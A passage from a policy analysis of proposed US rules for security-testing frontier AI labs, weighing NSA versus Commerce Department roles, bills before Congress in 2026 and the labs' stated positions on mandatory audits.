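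The NSA would also hold too many roles. Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu was writing about model evaluations, but the objection is at least as strong for security tests, because an agency that wrote the standard, attacked the lab and judged the result would have little reason to admit that its test had been unrealistic or reckless.

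A civilian regulator with NSA testers would separate those jobs, much as RAND proposed. Commerce would choose the labs, approve each plan, receive the findings and order repairs, while the NSA supplied people and methods. Commerce could publish its rules, and a lab could challenge its orders in open court. But Commerce would need enough experts of its own to argue with the testers. The NSA might also call its staff back during a crisis, when foreign attacks on the labs were most likely. Commerce isn't neutral either, since it promotes American exports and has already used its export powers against Anthropic.

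Commerce also cannot prevent NSA testers from remembering what they learn. Congress could bar them from foreign hacking operations for a year after a test, but the NSA has few people with these skills and might send less experienced testers instead. A duty to report flaws to suppliers would work better, because flaws are of little use to anyone once suppliers repair them.

Private testers accredited by the NSA would relieve the staff shortage. The agency already certifies the military's red teams, according to Mitch and colleagues, so it knows how to set standards for testers. But private firms usually can't work from classified intelligence, and a firm that the lab chose and paid would have a reason to go easy on it. Mitch and colleagues describe how some scanning tools used to check compliance with payment card industry standards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses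 got certificates.

The regulator could pick and pay the testers, which would remove much of that conflict. The statute would have to protect them expressly, because the hacking law's exception covers government agencies but doesn't mention private firms. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, since the testers would be searching on the government's behalf. Liu's proposal for model evaluations suggests a compromise. It would use federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

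The best arrangement is probably a civilian regulator that uses NSA testers for the few labs that foreign states most want to steal from, and accredited testers for more frequent routine checks. An NSA-led program could start sooner because the regulator doesn't exist yet. But it would leave the NSA without an independent check during the early tests, when one is especially important because those tests would probably reveal the most weaknesses.

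### The bills before Congress

Congress had not passed a law requiring such tests by early December 2026, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bill most relevant to weight theft is the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025. It would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI against theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers. NSA staff would review companies' documents, interview experts and visit AI development sites.

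The bill gives the NSA no right to enter those places if a company refuses. The playbook would identify levels of security that might need substantial government involvement, but under subsection (f) this task does not authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action. The disclaimer covers only that task, but the rest of the bill gives no power over companies either. The sponsors overstated the bill's effect in the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), which says it would protect AI systems by "implementing cybersecurity standards".

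A year later, the bill was still in the House Intelligence Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*. By then Congress had enacted a similar idea in the December 2025 defense act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* explains that the NSA director must write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The section mainly imposes duties on the government, so the example lab may ignore the guidance.

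Other bills would mainly compel companies to submit their models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a mandatory Energy Department program for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to evaluate powerful models before release, including for their usefulness in cyberattacks, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). That access would not let the NSA attack the servers that store the models.

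Most recent proposals would give the Commerce Department the leading role. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer, would require outside audits and reports of serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two proposals from early December. In all three, a new regulator in Commerce would oversee evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

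| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Binding safety standards | Bipartisan discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before each release | Newly announced Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill; Obernolte not formally on it |

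The MONITOR Act comes closest to matching the NRC's bargaining power, because a regulator that issues licenses could make a security test a condition of the license. The SAFE AI Act would put officials inside the labs, but to test models rather than networks. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, according to Hashim and colleagues. Sponsors could add a section on attack tests to any of the three bills, but they would have to decide what role, if any, the NSA would have.

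Earlier proposals tried to limit state regulation. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a June draft from Trahan and Obernolte that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted something similar in September, along with a power to block unsafe models. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so they may lose support from companies that want one national rule.

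Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take control. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI regulation that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

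### What the labs have asked for

The largest developers say they want binding rules. On September 9, OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Its requests included stronger cybersecurity requirements and common rules for independent assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, noted that a company asking for rules usually wants a particular kind of regulation.

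On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the labs. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he also wanted the government to have the authority to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on the most powerful systems that would require labs to prove their safeguards before going further.

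These requests are useful evidence that the labs would accept outsiders on their premises, but weaker evidence that they would accept an NSA attack on their networks, which none of the proposals reported here mentions. Still, a company that supports compulsory audits would find it awkward to argue against checking whether a spy could steal its models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This objection is strong against rules that cover everyone, but much weaker against security tests for a few developers whose weights a foreign government would spend months trying to steal.

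Sacks's point would matter more for a startup about to cross the threshold. The government could test it for free, but the company would still have to pay for the repairs. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict security rules could keep smaller firms out of the market and slow American developers while Chinese ones face no similar burden. Congress could reduce the problem by giving new entrants more time and lighter requirements at first, but their weights would be less secure in the meantime.

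Other critics think the companies already have too much influence. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations asked for standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

The administration's position has become less clear. In its June order, it promised a voluntary system, but Bullock noted that senior officials had also talked about mandatory review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors also examined how the labs protect their model weights, Congress could decide whether to have the NSA test the labs with some evidence of how much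 private testers can find.
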